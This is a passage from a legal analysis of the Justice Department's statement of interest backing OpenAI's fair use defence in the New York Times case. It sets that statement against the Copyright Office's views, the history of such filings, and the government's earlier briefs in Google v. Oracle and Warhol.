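But the office treated this as a matter of degree that depends on how the developer uses the model. Training is most transformative when the model is for research or for a closed task such as content moderation. Training is hard to call transformative when the developer copies cartoons to generate pictures of their characters. Many uses fall in between, and training a model to make works for the same audience as the originals is "at best, modestly transformative". The office was also doubtful about systems that answer a user's question by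 looking up news articles and summarising them. The department's argument does not cover those systems, since the lookup happens after training.

The department read the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision as a reason to look at training alone, while the office read it as a reason to look past the act of copying to its ultimate goal. Older cases also support the office's reading. When the Second Circuit approved Google's scanning of books, it considered what Google would do with the scans and how much text readers would see.

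*Google v. Oracle* also looks less helpful to OpenAI under the office's reasoning. Programmers sometimes have to copy code to make new software work with an existing system. The office saw no such technical need for a developer who copies images or recordings to produce more images or recordings. Its examples did not include newspaper articles, but the Times could make a similar argument about prose.

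The office accepted the dilution theory of market harm while admitting that it was in "uncharted territory". It started from the statute, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect. It used romance novels as its example, as Judge Chhabria did the following month. It added that musicians could lose income when AI-generated songs take a share of a streaming service's royalty pool.

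The Copyright Office saw some merit in government intervention, but it preferred to let the market work out licensing arrangements for now and did not ask for compulsory licensing (Cline Williams, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The department answered all this in one footnote. It noted that the Register was challenging her removal, called her reasoning on dilution "threadbare", and said her view "does not warrant deference". It cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reading.

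The criticism is partly fair, because the office's discussion of dilution is short and names no court that had adopted the theory. But the department went too far in claiming that the Register had ignored the cases on separating one use from another. The office discussed *Warhol* at length and interpreted its requirements differently than the department does.

### Joan Didion and Hemingway

The filing uses the writer Joan Didion as an example. As a teenager, she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and her own books later competed with other authors' books. The department argued that Judge Chhabria's logic would treat her practice and her published work as a single use, so she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published something.

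The example counts against the broadest version of the dilution theory. Writers learn from other writers and then compete with them, and copyright law has never treated this as an injury. If competition from new, dissimilar work were enough to make the earlier copying unlawful, much of the ordinary training of writers could be unlawful too.

The Hemingway analogy is much weaker against Judge Chhabria's reasoning, because he was worried about the volume of machine-made books. Under his test, one novelist would have almost no effect on the market for Hemingway. The department also changed the basis for liability. In *Kadrey*, the alleged infringement was the copying of books for training, and the later competition mattered only as evidence of harm. On that approach, Hemingway could at most have complained about Didion typing out his work, not about each book she wrote.

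The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison with human learning more than a year earlier. It pointed out that fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn, and that a student cannot rely on it to copy every book in a library. People also remember what they read imperfectly, through their personalities and experience, whereas a developer makes exact copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed.

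The department could reply by citing the Supreme Court's instruction to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Millions of people have learned to write by imitating authors they admire, and together they compete with those authors far more than Didion did. This argument is better than the one about Didion alone, but it still leaves open the question the example was meant to answer, which is whether copyright law should treat a machine's output the same way.

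### The line between training and outputs

The law professor Matthew Sag has argued for over a decade that copying is generally fair use when a machine needs the text but the public does not get to read it. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) broadly agrees with the department, including on dilution, but calls its separation of training from outputs "a little bit too categorical".

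Sag imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He writes that it would be very artificial to say those stories are no evidence of why the developer copied the books. He doesn't think this reasoning would hurt OpenAI's case, because OpenAI trains on a vast and varied collection, and a few articles extracted under abnormal conditions don't change the purpose of that training. He thinks judges should analyse training and outputs separately, but consider how the developer controls outputs when they rule on training.

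The department did not keep training and outputs separate either, though it had drawn that distinction itself. To show that training is transformative, it listed things the finished model can do, such as editing emails and writing skits. Nearly all the public benefits it cited are things that people make with outputs. If these count in favour of training, Judge Stein may wonder why harmful outputs should not count against it.

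The department could answer that a copier's purpose always concerns what comes later, while an infringing output is a separate wrong that the owner can sue over. This answer is reasonable for articles the model recites, but it doesn't help with dilution, because each competing work may be lawful and no judge would then consider their combined effect. To defeat the dilution claim, the department needs its second argument, that competition without substantial similarity is not a copyright harm. That argument has more support in the case law and is the one the plaintiffs most need to overcome.

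Copyright owners also dispute the claim that training has nothing to do with expression. The Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that AI companies want published books "precisely because of their expressive content". The office agreed that the choice and arrangement of words, which models learn from, is the essence of linguistic expression. This weakens the department's description of training as learning statistical patterns, since an author's style consists of patterns too. But even in the office's view, training that learns from expression can be transformative, though it is not automatically so.

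### Lost licence fees

The department said little about lost licence fees, though copyright owners want payment for training and some already receive it. In a brief described in Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026), groups including the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild argued that unlicensed training is not transformative and interferes with the deals that owners are signing with technology companies. A Times spokesman also demanded payment when he responded in NOTUS to the government's filing.

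Judge Chhabria dismissed this kind of loss as circular, but Judge Stein has to consider *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a Second Circuit decision from the 1990s about company researchers who photocopied journal articles. The judges there recognised the circularity and dealt with it by counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The department did not cite *Texaco*, and it did not discuss licence fees in its pages on market harm.

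The filing notes elsewhere that publishers can sell AI companies special access to real-time or paywalled material however the courts rule on training, and that publishers have already done so. But some deals cover training itself. The Copyright Office cited a 2023 agreement that let OpenAI train on part of the Associated Press's archive, and collected later examples from news, academic publishing and stock photography.

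Sag replies that these deals cover a tiny fraction of the text a leading model needs. Collecting societies such as ASCAP, which licenses music, can handle millions of rights, but he doubts any system could handle billions. He thinks the department should have made this argument more clearly.

He may well be right about the whole internet, but the newspapers do not need a market for the whole internet. A few publishers own large archives and already negotiate with AI companies, so they can argue that a market for their own work exists. Whether that market is mature enough to satisfy *Texaco* depends on evidence, and the filing gives Judge Stein almost no help in deciding that question.

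### How the filing came about

In October 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, asked the administration to help AI companies in court. The group requested an executive order in its response to the White House science office's call for comments on AI innovation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), it wanted the Justice and Commerce Departments to oppose the certification of large classes of copyright owners and to challenge "heavily compounded" damages.

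In *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, Dayen (2025) reports that the group also wanted the departments to file amicus briefs or intervene. It told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that AI companies could face up to $1.5 trillion in liability. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is on Dayen's list of the group's corporate partners.

Most commenters did not ask for this. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue*, found that groups on both sides of the fair use dispute told the White House to leave it to the courts. Pedigo (2025), in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, attacked the request on behalf of a publishers' trade body, warning that a fair use policy would devalue publishers' content and erode licensing. Raw Story's *Top right-wing allies beg Trump to ditch 'un-American and absurd' policy* describes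 a letter in which thirteen conservative allies of the president, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged Kratsios and the Attorney General to change course on fair use.

Ten months after the request, the Justice Department did part of what the Chamber of Progress had wanted by filing a brief that supported fair use. The brief did not discuss class certification and mentioned damages only in its footnote on remedies. Sag traces the administration's position to the January 2025 executive order and its AI Action Plan, both of which came before the request, so the filing does not prove that the lobbying worked.

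Two of the three officials named on the filing, Stanley Woodward and Michael Weisbuch, are from the Associate Attorney General's office, which suggests the filing came from near the top of the department. Sag did not know whether this was normal but thought the filing did not feel like "a routine submission". Woodward called it "historic" in a post on X and wrote that the administration would not let a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" put the country at a disadvantage.

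Some observers have asked whether the government had another motive. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of the government taking a 5% stake in the company. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told NOTUS that such a stake would align the government's interests with OpenAI's. NOTUS described the deal as only a possibility, so for now it is more a reason to watch the government's later filings than an explanation of this one.

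Fischer and Flynn reported on 19 September that the filing had surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office, which advises the executive branch on intellectual property, and the Copyright Office. They also noted that no career antitrust lawyers had signed it, though such lawyers sign many statements of interest. The missing signatures probably mean little in a copyright case, but the agencies' surprise suggests that the department announced the government's view of fair use without consulting the offices that know most about copyright. Their report relies on unnamed sources. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

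## How the Justice Department has used statements of interest

The Justice Department files statements of interest in a tiny share of lawsuits, but it files many more than it did twenty years ago, and on many more subjects. Exact numbers are scarce because the department had no public register covering all its divisions when researchers began counting. The best figures come from Zapana's 2017 study across all fields of law, Bartholomew's 2024 study of antitrust, and the department's list of its own antitrust filings.

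### Foreign ships and federal money

One of the earliest filings concerned *The Cassius*, a French ship that faced two lawsuits for allegedly breaking federal law. In 1796 a US Attorney, acting on the president's instructions, filed a "suggestion" in a federal court in Pennsylvania, arguing that American courts had no power over an official French vessel. Zapana recounts that for generations afterward, the government gave its views in other people's lawsuits only on foreign ships, foreign policy, claims against federal officials, and its own property, contracts and employees.

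To see how much the practice had changed since then, Zapana, a Harvard law student at the time, searched the internet, the federal courts' online record system and three commercial legal databases. He looked for cases in which the government filed a statement in a trial court but never became a party. He found 614 since 1925, all but 17 of them in federal court.

Zapana classed 490 of these cases as "traditional". Of those, 310 concerned federal property, contracts, records or employees, 156 concerned foreign policy, and 24 concerned the powers of Congress, such as its power to override state law. The False Claims Act, the whistleblower law in the *Ruckh* case, accounts for 195 of the 310 and nearly a third of all the cases he found. The government has an obvious interest in those cases because the whistleblowers are suing over its money.

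The other 124 cases raised what Zapana called "modern" interests, mostly in civil rights. The first dates from February 1994, and their share then grew quickly.

| Period | Cases found | Modern cases | Modern share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | 159 | 7 | 4.4% |
| 2006–2011 | 242 | 35 | 14.5% |
| 2012–2015 | 213 | 82 | 38.5% |

Zapana printed 83 modern cases for the last period, but 82 is the number that fits both his percentage and his total of 124.

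He acknowledged that his search has large gaps. It probably missed most federal filings from before 2000 and most state court filings from any year, because few of those records are online. He may also have missed some of the names the department gives these documents. Some of the apparent growth since the 1990s therefore reflects better record-keeping. Better record-keeping is a weaker explanation for the jump from 14.5% to 38.5%, since federal court records were widely available online in both periods.

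Statements were rare even at the end of his study. He found about 53 a year from 2012 to 2015. Plaintiffs filed 271,950 civil suits in federal trial courts in 2013, so there was roughly one statement for every five thousand new suits.

### Civil rights

Almost half of the modern statements, 60 of the 124, were about disability rights. Prisoners' rights came next with 11, followed by policing with seven, voting rights with six and data privacy with four. The Southern District of New York, where Judge Stein sits, received ten modern statements, the most that Zapana reported for any court.

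Bartholomew dates the government's use of statements of interest in civil rights cases to the 1960s, three decades before Zapana's first example. According to Zapana, the department mainly used other methods in those years. It had filed its first civil rights amicus brief in the Supreme Court in the 1940s, and in the 1960s and early 1970s it brought its own lawsuits or joined other people's as a party. The disagreement may be due to lost records, since his search could easily have missed old trial court filings.

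By the time statements became common, many judges had grown wary of large civil rights suits by the government. A statement let the department take part in a case at much lower cost and with less intrusion than by suing. In *Napper v. County of Sacramento*, for example, patients sued to stop a Californian county from closing most of its privately run outpatient mental health centres. Two months later the department filed a statement arguing that the plan would probably violate disability law and put patients in hospital. The county settled within two years. Zapana does not show that the statement caused the settlement, but he thinks the chance of influencing one is a good reason to file early, because a case that settles never reaches an appeals court.

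The department usually, but not always, sided with the person claiming a right. In 2005 it defended the New York police's random searches of bags on public transport. In *Floyd*, the challenge to the force's stop-and-frisk tactics, it took no position on whether the tactics were constitutional and argued only for an independent monitor if the judge found that they weren't. Zapana could not see why the department had picked these cases out of millions, when the local governments could have made the same arguments themselves. One could ask the same about the OpenAI case, since OpenAI and Microsoft have lawyers to argue for them.

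### Antitrust

The department filed its first antitrust statements of interest in 2009 and 2010, about a proposed settlement of the Google Books litigation. Until 2013, according to Bartholomew, it filed such statements either because a judge had asked for its views or to seek strong settlement terms for class members.

That changed under Makan Delrahim, who took charge of the Antitrust Division in September 2017. *Gov't Amicus Efforts Show Antitrust Policy Via Advocacy* (Meisner, Lowery and Ferrara, 2020) counts two antitrust amicus briefs in 2017, then 13 briefs and statements in 2018 and 26 in 2019, including those filed in appeals. The Justice Department's web page of antitrust filings, *Statements of Interest*, lists five trial court filings for 2018 and 18 for 2019. If the two sources use the same counting method, trial court filings account for the whole increase between those years.

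The department also began to describe its interest more broadly. From 2018 it said it was "principally responsible" for enforcing the federal antitrust laws and therefore had a strong interest in their "correct application". Bartholomew objects that Congress deliberately divided enforcement among the department, the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs, and that private plaintiffs bring more than 90% of the cases. The department continued to use similar language under the Biden administration, citing its interest in "promoting a correct interpretation" of antitrust law in a 2023 case about repairs to John Deere tractors.

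An interest this broad covers every antitrust case in the country. The department relied on the same kind of interest in its OpenAI filing, but its basis for doing so is weaker in copyright than in antitrust, where it enforces the statutes it is interpreting. It does prosecute criminal copyright infringement, but fair use usually comes up in civil suits, which copyright owners bring.

Bartholomew's figures end in 2022, but the department's list continues to 6 July 2026.

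| Administration | Bartholomew's count | Filings on the department's list |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 4 | 2 |
| Trump, first term | 22 | 31 |
| Biden | 13, to 2022 | 28 |
| Trump, second term | – | 21, to 6 July 2026 |

The columns differ because Bartholomew counted cases and also searched legal databases. The department lists each document, so a statement and a later reply in the same lawsuit count as two. On the department's list, the second Trump administration has averaged about 14 filings a year, roughly twice the average for Trump's first term or for Biden's. The administration had not yet matched the 2019 total of 18 in a single year, but it had made ten filings in 2026 by early July. The law firm Weil's *Piqued My Interest* suggests the administration may pass its earlier record.

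Weil counts 13 antitrust statements by the second Trump administration in its first year. The list has 13 for the calendar year 2025, but two date from Biden's last ten days in office. The department and the FTC filed one of those two in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the department filed its statement in the OpenAI copyright case.

Bartholomew warned in 2024 that the growth might not last, because the Biden administration had filed many of its statements to undo positions taken under Trump. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Ramps Up Unique Tool in Antitrust Suits to Shape Case Law* (2024) reported that observers expected the filings to continue whoever won that year's election. They did continue, and two and a half years after Bartholomew's warning, the practice looks well established. The department has filed antitrust statements about turkey, pork, frozen potatoes,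 professional baseball, college sports, estate agents' commissions and software that sets rents.

The department sometimes argues against enforcement. In Bartholomew's data, it did so in eight of 22 cases under Trump and six of 17 under Obama and Biden, just over a third in each group. She writes that it always opposed other government enforcers when they sued, as when it argued against the FTC's proposed remedy in the Qualcomm case, but her article also includes an exception. In 2022 the department supported the District of Columbia's suit against Amazon, asking the judge to reconsider his dismissal.

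### Patents and the media

*Trump DOJ sets unmatched pace for statements of interest in IP cases* (Ritti, 2026), published three days after the OpenAI filing, reported that the department was entering private intellectual property cases at nearly three times the rate of Trump's first term, and more often than under any other recent president. It was also entering them earlier and across a wider range of disputes. Ritti found that the department did not always argue for stronger intellectual property rights, and that American technological competitiveness was a more consistent theme. The department also began its argument for OpenAI with competitiveness.

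In patent cases, the department has argued for owners. In February 2026, it and the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) filed a statement in *Collision Communications v. Samsung*, where a Texas judge was deciding whether to issue a permanent injunction against Samsung. In its announcement, the USPTO stressed the need to preserve "incentives to innovate" and called injunctions fundamental to what a patent gives its owner. The government said it supported neither side on whether the judge should grant this one. The patent lawyer Rich was unconvinced, and in *USPTO and DOJ Statement of Interest in Collision Communications* called the filing another "thumb on the scale" for companies that own patents but do not make products.

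The department has argued for strong patent remedies in one court and for the free use of copyrighted text in another. The two positions are compatible, since patents and copyrights serve different purposes, but general support for intellectual property does not explain both. The department brought the USPTO into the patent filing, while its copyright filing reportedly surprised the agency.

Fischer and Flynn place the OpenAI filing among several cases in which the Trump administration has helped AI firms, media allies or people suing news organisations. In one, Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. once led, sued several news outlets, including the Washington Post. The department filed a statement supporting the group's antitrust claim in July 2025.

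Another example is the fight over Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. The department had cleared the deal, but twelve states and the Writers Guild of America sued to stop it. Paramount asked the judge to make them post a $1.88 billion bond, which could compensate the company for the delay if it eventually won. According to Insurance Journal's *Paramount Seeks $1.9 Billion Bond From States in Merger Lawsuit* (2026), Paramount would owe Warner's shareholders about $650 million a quarter if the merger closed after September. The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, had already declined in July to require a bond because the states were suing to protect important public interests.

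The states argued that Paramount had brought these costs on itself. The company had offered the quarterly payments to persuade Warner to drop an earlier deal with Netflix, according to *California, Writers Guild ask court to reject Paramount request for $1.9 billion bond* (Chmielewski, 2026). On 15 September, two weeks after the OpenAI filing, the department filed a statement on Paramount's side. The headline of *Trump's DOJ Says States Should Pay Paramount's $1.88 Billion Bond* (Lindsay, 2026) makes the government's position sound firmer than it was. Law360's *DOJ Says States Could Owe Bond In Paramount Merger Case* reports that the department thought the states and the guild might have to post a bond, but only if the order they had won was truly an injunction.

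These cases give some support to Fischer and Flynn's reading. The OpenAI and Children's Health Defense filings helped opponents of large newspapers, and the Paramount filing helped a media company against states that wanted to block a merger the department had approved. But three filings are a small sample, and most of the antitrust statements since January 2025 have nothing to do with the news media. The administration's public enthusiasm for AI is also enough to explain the OpenAI filing.

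### The case against the practice

Critics' first complaint is about how the department chooses its cases. It has published no guidelines, and outsiders rarely learn who asked for a statement. In 2015 the New York Times reported that civil rights groups had "flooded" the department with requests. Zapana, who largely approved of the resulting statements, warned that corporations and wealthy individuals could make requests too, and that the department's response might depend on who was president. The public knows about the Chamber of Progress's request because the group was answering a public call for comments, not because the department disclosed it.

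People tend to judge the practice by what they think of the president. Under Trump, critics of the department's antitrust statements called them "dangerous" and "politically motivated". When the Biden administration used statements to help plaintiffs, one expert called this "nothing but good" for them. Bartholomew argues that neither reaction helps much in deciding whether the department should file statements at all, and the same is true of the reactions to the OpenAI filing.

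A change of president can also change how the department interprets the same law. In 2016 the department took a strict position against employers who agree not to hire each other's workers. In 2019 it advised judges to treat such agreements more leniently when they were part of a restaurant franchise. By 2022 it was trying to withdraw that advice, including in the McDonald's case. A future administration could reverse the OpenAI filing in the same way.

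Congress wrote the antitrust laws in very broad terms and left judges to interpret them. Bartholomew argues that the executive intrudes on that job when it regularly tells judges the correct answer, and that some judges may rely on it too heavily. She quotes Justice William Douglas's warning that a court could become "a mere errand boy for the Executive Branch". She also quotes Judge Alonso, who said in the McDonald's case that he could not have too much information, but that the Constitution requires judges to guard their independence jealously.

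This argument goes too far if it treats a brief as an intrusion merely because the executive wrote it. Judges regularly hear confident claims about the law from both sides and can ignore the government's as easily as anyone else's. The worry is more realistic when a judge follows the government without explaining why. Bartholomew found that judges often leave unclear how a statement influenced them, but she concedes she cannot show that the statements have slowed the development of antitrust law.

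Judges have complained when the government argued about facts. In a 1981 employment case, the First Circuit rejected as "improper" a government brief that mostly recited facts favourable to the worker.

In a 2012 Montana voting case, the department supported Native American voters with a professor's testimony that they had significantly less access to voting than white residents. The judge said that the record had already established this and that the government had "ignored" the legal issue that would decide the case.

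Statements can also delay a case and add to the parties' expenses. In *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN*, a jury found for a company that had challenged a competitor's acquisition of another manufacturer. While the two sides were arguing over whether the competitor should have to sell the acquired business, the department filed a statement about the remedy. The defence called it "an absolute game-changer", and the plaintiff said it supported the sale. The judge appointed an outside expert to evaluate the department's recommendations, took another round of briefs and ordered the sale anyway. Bartholomew blames the statement for a long delay that did not improve the decision. She found that in other cases the department merely repeated one side's arguments.

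### The defence

Supporters reply that statements require few government resources and are useful to judges. Delrahim told a Senate panel in 2019 that they let his division respond earlier to developments in the case law and have "an outsized impact with our resources", according to MLex's *DOJ weighs in on more antitrust cases, with mixed success*. The Biden administration had the same reason to favor them, since its antitrust division was short of money and asking Congress for more.

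Statements of interest save the department effort but shift some of the burden to the parties, who have to answer one more brief. Bartholomew's examples don't show how often that burden is serious. *JELD-WEN* was an unusually messy case, and a statement filed before the main briefs, like the one in the OpenAI litigation, should cause much less disruption.

In a 2008 survey cited by Zapana, 86.4% of 227 federal trial judges called government amicus briefs moderately or very helpful. The survey predates the department's first antitrust statement of interest and covered government briefs in general, so it is weak evidence of how judges view the more political filings that worry critics. Even Bartholomew accepts that a judge hearing a first antitrust case may benefit from the department's 130 years of experience. The OpenAI filing is harder to defend this way, because the government's main copyright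 expertise is in the Copyright Office, which had reached a different conclusion.

### Proposals for reform

Zapana wanted the department to keep using statements but be more open about them. He proposed a searchable public website with every statement from every division. The department would also disclose whether private groups had contacted it about a case, name the lobbyists who appeared most often, and report each year how many requests it received. He cited as a model the department's existing website on one part of disability law, where it posts its statements together with its general view of the law.

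He also suggested guidelines for the manual that federal prosecutors use. Under these, a statement should begin by explaining the government's interest and should generally argue only about the law. The department should also warn the court early and propose a timetable for replies. The OpenAI filing would have met many of these guidelines, since it opened with the federal interests, arrived before the summary judgment motions and offered no evidence about OpenAI's conduct. The disclosure rules would have made more difference, because the public would have learned whether OpenAI, Microsoft or a trade group had asked the department to file.

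Bartholomew doubts that a manual would restrain anyone, because the department could rewrite it when a new administration wanted more freedom. She wants Congress to amend section 517 to list interests that do not count, including views on procedure and on the meaning of the antitrust laws. She also wants judges to explain how much a statement influenced them, so that appeals courts can correct those who defer too much.

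Her amendment would be binding, but it might be easy to get around. Even if Congress extended it to copyright, the department could cite its other interests in the OpenAI case and make the same argument about fair use.

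## The government's usual place in copyright disputes is on appeal

When the US government takes a side in a private copyright case, it usually does so in the Supreme Court. By then the parties have gathered their evidence, a trial judge and an appeals court have ruled, and the justices have chosen a specific question to answer. The Solicitor General files an amicus brief for the government and often sends a lawyer to argue alongside one of the parties. These briefs have mostly supported copyright owners. In the Court's fair use cases of 2021 and 2023, the Solicitor General argued that the copying was not fair use.

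### Who writes the brief

The justices may invite the government's views while they are still deciding whether to hear a case. In *Cox v. Sony*, a case about whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy, they asked for the Solicitor General's views on 25 November 2024 and received them on 27 May 2025, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog. The presidency had changed hands by then, so the Trump administration answered a request made to the Biden administration.

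Once the Court has agreed to hear a case, the Solicitor General can file without an invitation, as happened in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson reports in *Did the Solicitor General Hijack the Warhol v. Goldsmith Case?* (2024) that the office met the parties' lawyers in early May 2022, about three months before it filed its brief. The office then asked for argument time on the photographer's side and a longer argument overall in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the United States for Leave to Participate in Oral Argument* (2022).

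The Solicitor General also works with the agencies that have expertise in copyright. Lawyers from the Copyright Office, including its general counsel, signed the government's briefs in both *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*. Lawyers from the Commerce Department, which includes the Patent and Trademark Office, also signed the *Google v. Oracle* brief. In both briefs, the government explained its interest by citing these agencies' work, such as advising Congress and the courts on copyright.

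In the OpenAI case, nobody from the Copyright Office signed the statement of interest, and the US Department of Justice mentioned that office's work only to reject it. Copyright Office signatures on a brief show that the government's copyright specialists were willing to endorse the argument, but not how much the office contributed or whether its views prevailed.

The Solicitor General's briefs have also drawn criticism. Samuelson writes that the office used to stay out of most private cases unless the result would affect federal law enforcement or the running of an agency. She doubts that the government had a meaningful interest in *Warhol*. Zapana found that the government has become similarly less restrained about filing in the trial courts, so the broad interests claimed in the OpenAI filing are part of a wider change.

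### Five Supreme Court cases

The main copyright cases of this kind since 2013 are below.

| Case | Side the government took | The government's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kirtsaeng v. Wiley* (2013) | Copyright owner | The right to resell a copy one has bought does not cover textbooks made abroad | Court disagreed, 6–3 |
| *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) | Copyright owners | A company that streams broadcast television to subscribers is performing it publicly and needs a licence | Court agreed, 6–3 |
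| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Copyright owner | Copyright protects Oracle's code, and Google's copying was not fair use | Court found fair use, 6–2 |
| *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) | Copyright owner | Licensing Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine was not transformative | Court agreed, 7–2 |
| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Internet provider | A provider is liable for customers' infringement only if it has culpable intent | Court agreed; all nine justices ruled for Cox |

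The government sided with copyright owners in four of the five cases, under presidents of both parties. Masnick complains on Techdirt that the government has often supported a broad view of copyright in the rare copyright cases it has entered. The table mostly supports his claim, although only two of the cases depended on fair use.

*Cox* is the exception. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out part of the case against Cox but held that supplying a product while knowing that the buyer will use it to infringe is enough for contributory liability, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). The Supreme Court required intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research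 Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Schmitz's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2026) reports that seven justices joined the Court's opinion and two agreed only with the result.

The law firm Sterne Kessler thinks the Court's test closely followed the Solicitor General's position. Its article, *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, adds that the justices largely accepted the government's reading of earlier cases. So the second Trump administration had already helped a technology company against copyright owners before it filed in the OpenAI case. But *Cox* was about responsibility for other people's copying. The government's record on whether a company's own copying is fair favored copyright owners.

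### Arguing against Google

The dispute between Google and Oracle reached the Supreme Court twice. In 2015, after the Federal Circuit held that copyright could protect Oracle's code, the Obama administration's Solicitor General advised the justices not to hear Google's appeal, and they declined it. A jury later found that Google's copying was fair use, but the Federal Circuit reversed that finding. Google went back to the Supreme Court, and in 2019 the Trump administration's Solicitor General also advised against hearing the case, but this time the justices took it. *U.S. Government Gets It Wrong on Critical Software IP Case (Again)*, a post on Project DISCO, an industry association's blog, criticized the 2019 recommendation.

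The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent* (2020) argues, under one of its two main headings, that Google's copying "was not fair use". Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code", which names and organises ready-made functions so that programmers can call them, but had written its own code to carry out the functions.

Noel Francisco, then Solicitor General, argued that Google's copying was not transformative because the copied lines did the same job in Android as in Java. Surrounding copied code with new code does not give it a new purpose, just as a poet does not give someone else's poem a new purpose by printing it in his own collection. Francisco also saw clear market harm, since Amazon had used the existence of Android to negotiate a steep discount on its Java licence for Kindle tablets. Google also did not need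 to copy, because Apple and Microsoft had built phone systems without Oracle's code.

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Court ruled for Google on all four factors. Justice Breyer accepted that Google had used the code partly for its original purpose, but still considered the copying transformative because of what it let programmers create. He also read the Kindle evidence differently, as a sign of two separate markets, with Java in simpler devices and Android in more advanced ones such as the Kindle Fire. He cited supporting briefs from Microsoft, a group of computer scientists and the R Street Institute, a think tank, but did not cite the government's brief.

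### Relying on a decision the government opposed

Five years later, the department cited *Google v. Oracle* throughout its OpenAI filing and took its closing words from the opinion. It did not mention that the government had urged the opposite result during Trump's first term. This isn't improper, since government lawyers have to work with Supreme Court decisions whether or not they wanted them. Masnick even praises the department for citing cases that earlier administrations disliked. But given the government's earlier position, the department can't present its broad reading of *Google v. Oracle* as a long-held government view.

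The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. In 2020 the Department of Justice accepted that copying code could be transformative in other settings, such as when the code is copied to check it for plagiarism. It also noted that courts had generally approved of copying code to learn how a product works, so long as the new, compatible product did not contain the old code. It objected to Google's copying because the copied lines stayed in Android and went on sale.

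A developer could argue that it copies articles to train a language model, which normally gives users text that differs from those articles. The reverse-engineering cases that the government discussed in 2020 therefore seem closer to AI training than Google's copying was. The department did not cite those cases in its OpenAI filing.

The government's statements about licensing are harder to reconcile. In 2020 it listed fourteen companies that had licensed parts of Java, including IBM, Sony and Samsung, as evidence that Oracle's copyright did not seriously obstruct innovation. In 2026 it predicted that paid licences for training would hamper innovation. It could answer that Java had one owner, while the works in a training collection have many. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently only if licensing from so many owners is impractical, a question the department left open.

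*Google v. Oracle* may also be a weaker precedent for OpenAI than the filing suggests, because Breyer tied the ruling to the kind of code at issue. He thought declaring code was further from the core of copyright than most computer programs are. Much of its value came from the time programmers had spent learning it, and he saw no reason for copyright to let Oracle benefit from their effort. Newspaper articles differ on both counts. Breyer did say that copyright may protect factual works less strongly than fiction, which helps OpenAI against the Times but not against the novelists.

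The department hid this limit by shortening one passage. It described the Court as applying traditional copyright concepts "to this different kind of" circumstance, but Breyer's phrase ended with "copyrighted work". He was talking about computer programs, which are hard to fit into copyright because they are mainly functional. Just before that, he wrote that the Court was not changing its earlier fair use cases, and his examples included cases about "journalistic writings". Quoting that line could help the Times.

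The department also relied on Breyer's discussion of public benefits to argue that the fourth factor favours OpenAI. But Breyer wrote that questions about such benefits are not always relevant to fair use, even for computer programs. Judge Stein may still weigh the benefits of language models, but *Google v. Oracle* does not require courts to do so in every case.

### The argument the government won with in Warhol

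The department has a stronger claim to *Warhol* because the government helped shape that decision. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid $400 to use the photograph as the reference for an illustration it commissioned from Warhol, who made sixteen pictures from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the magazine's parent company for about $10,000, and Goldsmith received no money or credit.

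The foundation asked the Supreme Court whether a work of art is transformative when it conveys a different meaning from its source. Elizabeth Prelogar, the Solicitor General under Biden, argued in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* that the justices should consider only the 2016 licence, not whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures in 1984. She said the licensed portrait served the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, illustrating a magazine article about Prince. She warned that treating a new meaning as enough by itself would "dramatically expand the scope of fair use".

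Seven justices adopted her focus on the licence and ruled for Goldsmith. Samuelson argues that the government in effect hijacked the case, because both lower courts and most of the other amicus briefs had concentrated on the making of the pictures. She thinks neither the parties nor the other amici had a fair chance to answer the new theory.

The charge is a little too strong. Goldsmith's lawyers had told the Second Circuit that she wanted only compensation, and the Supreme Court concluded that she had given up her wider claims. The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, who signed the brief, told Samuelson that she believed only the 2016 licence had been before the lower courts. The justices also don't accept every attempt to change the question. Samuelson notes that in *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), a case about cheerleading uniforms, they criticised the Solicitor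 General for an argument no party had made.

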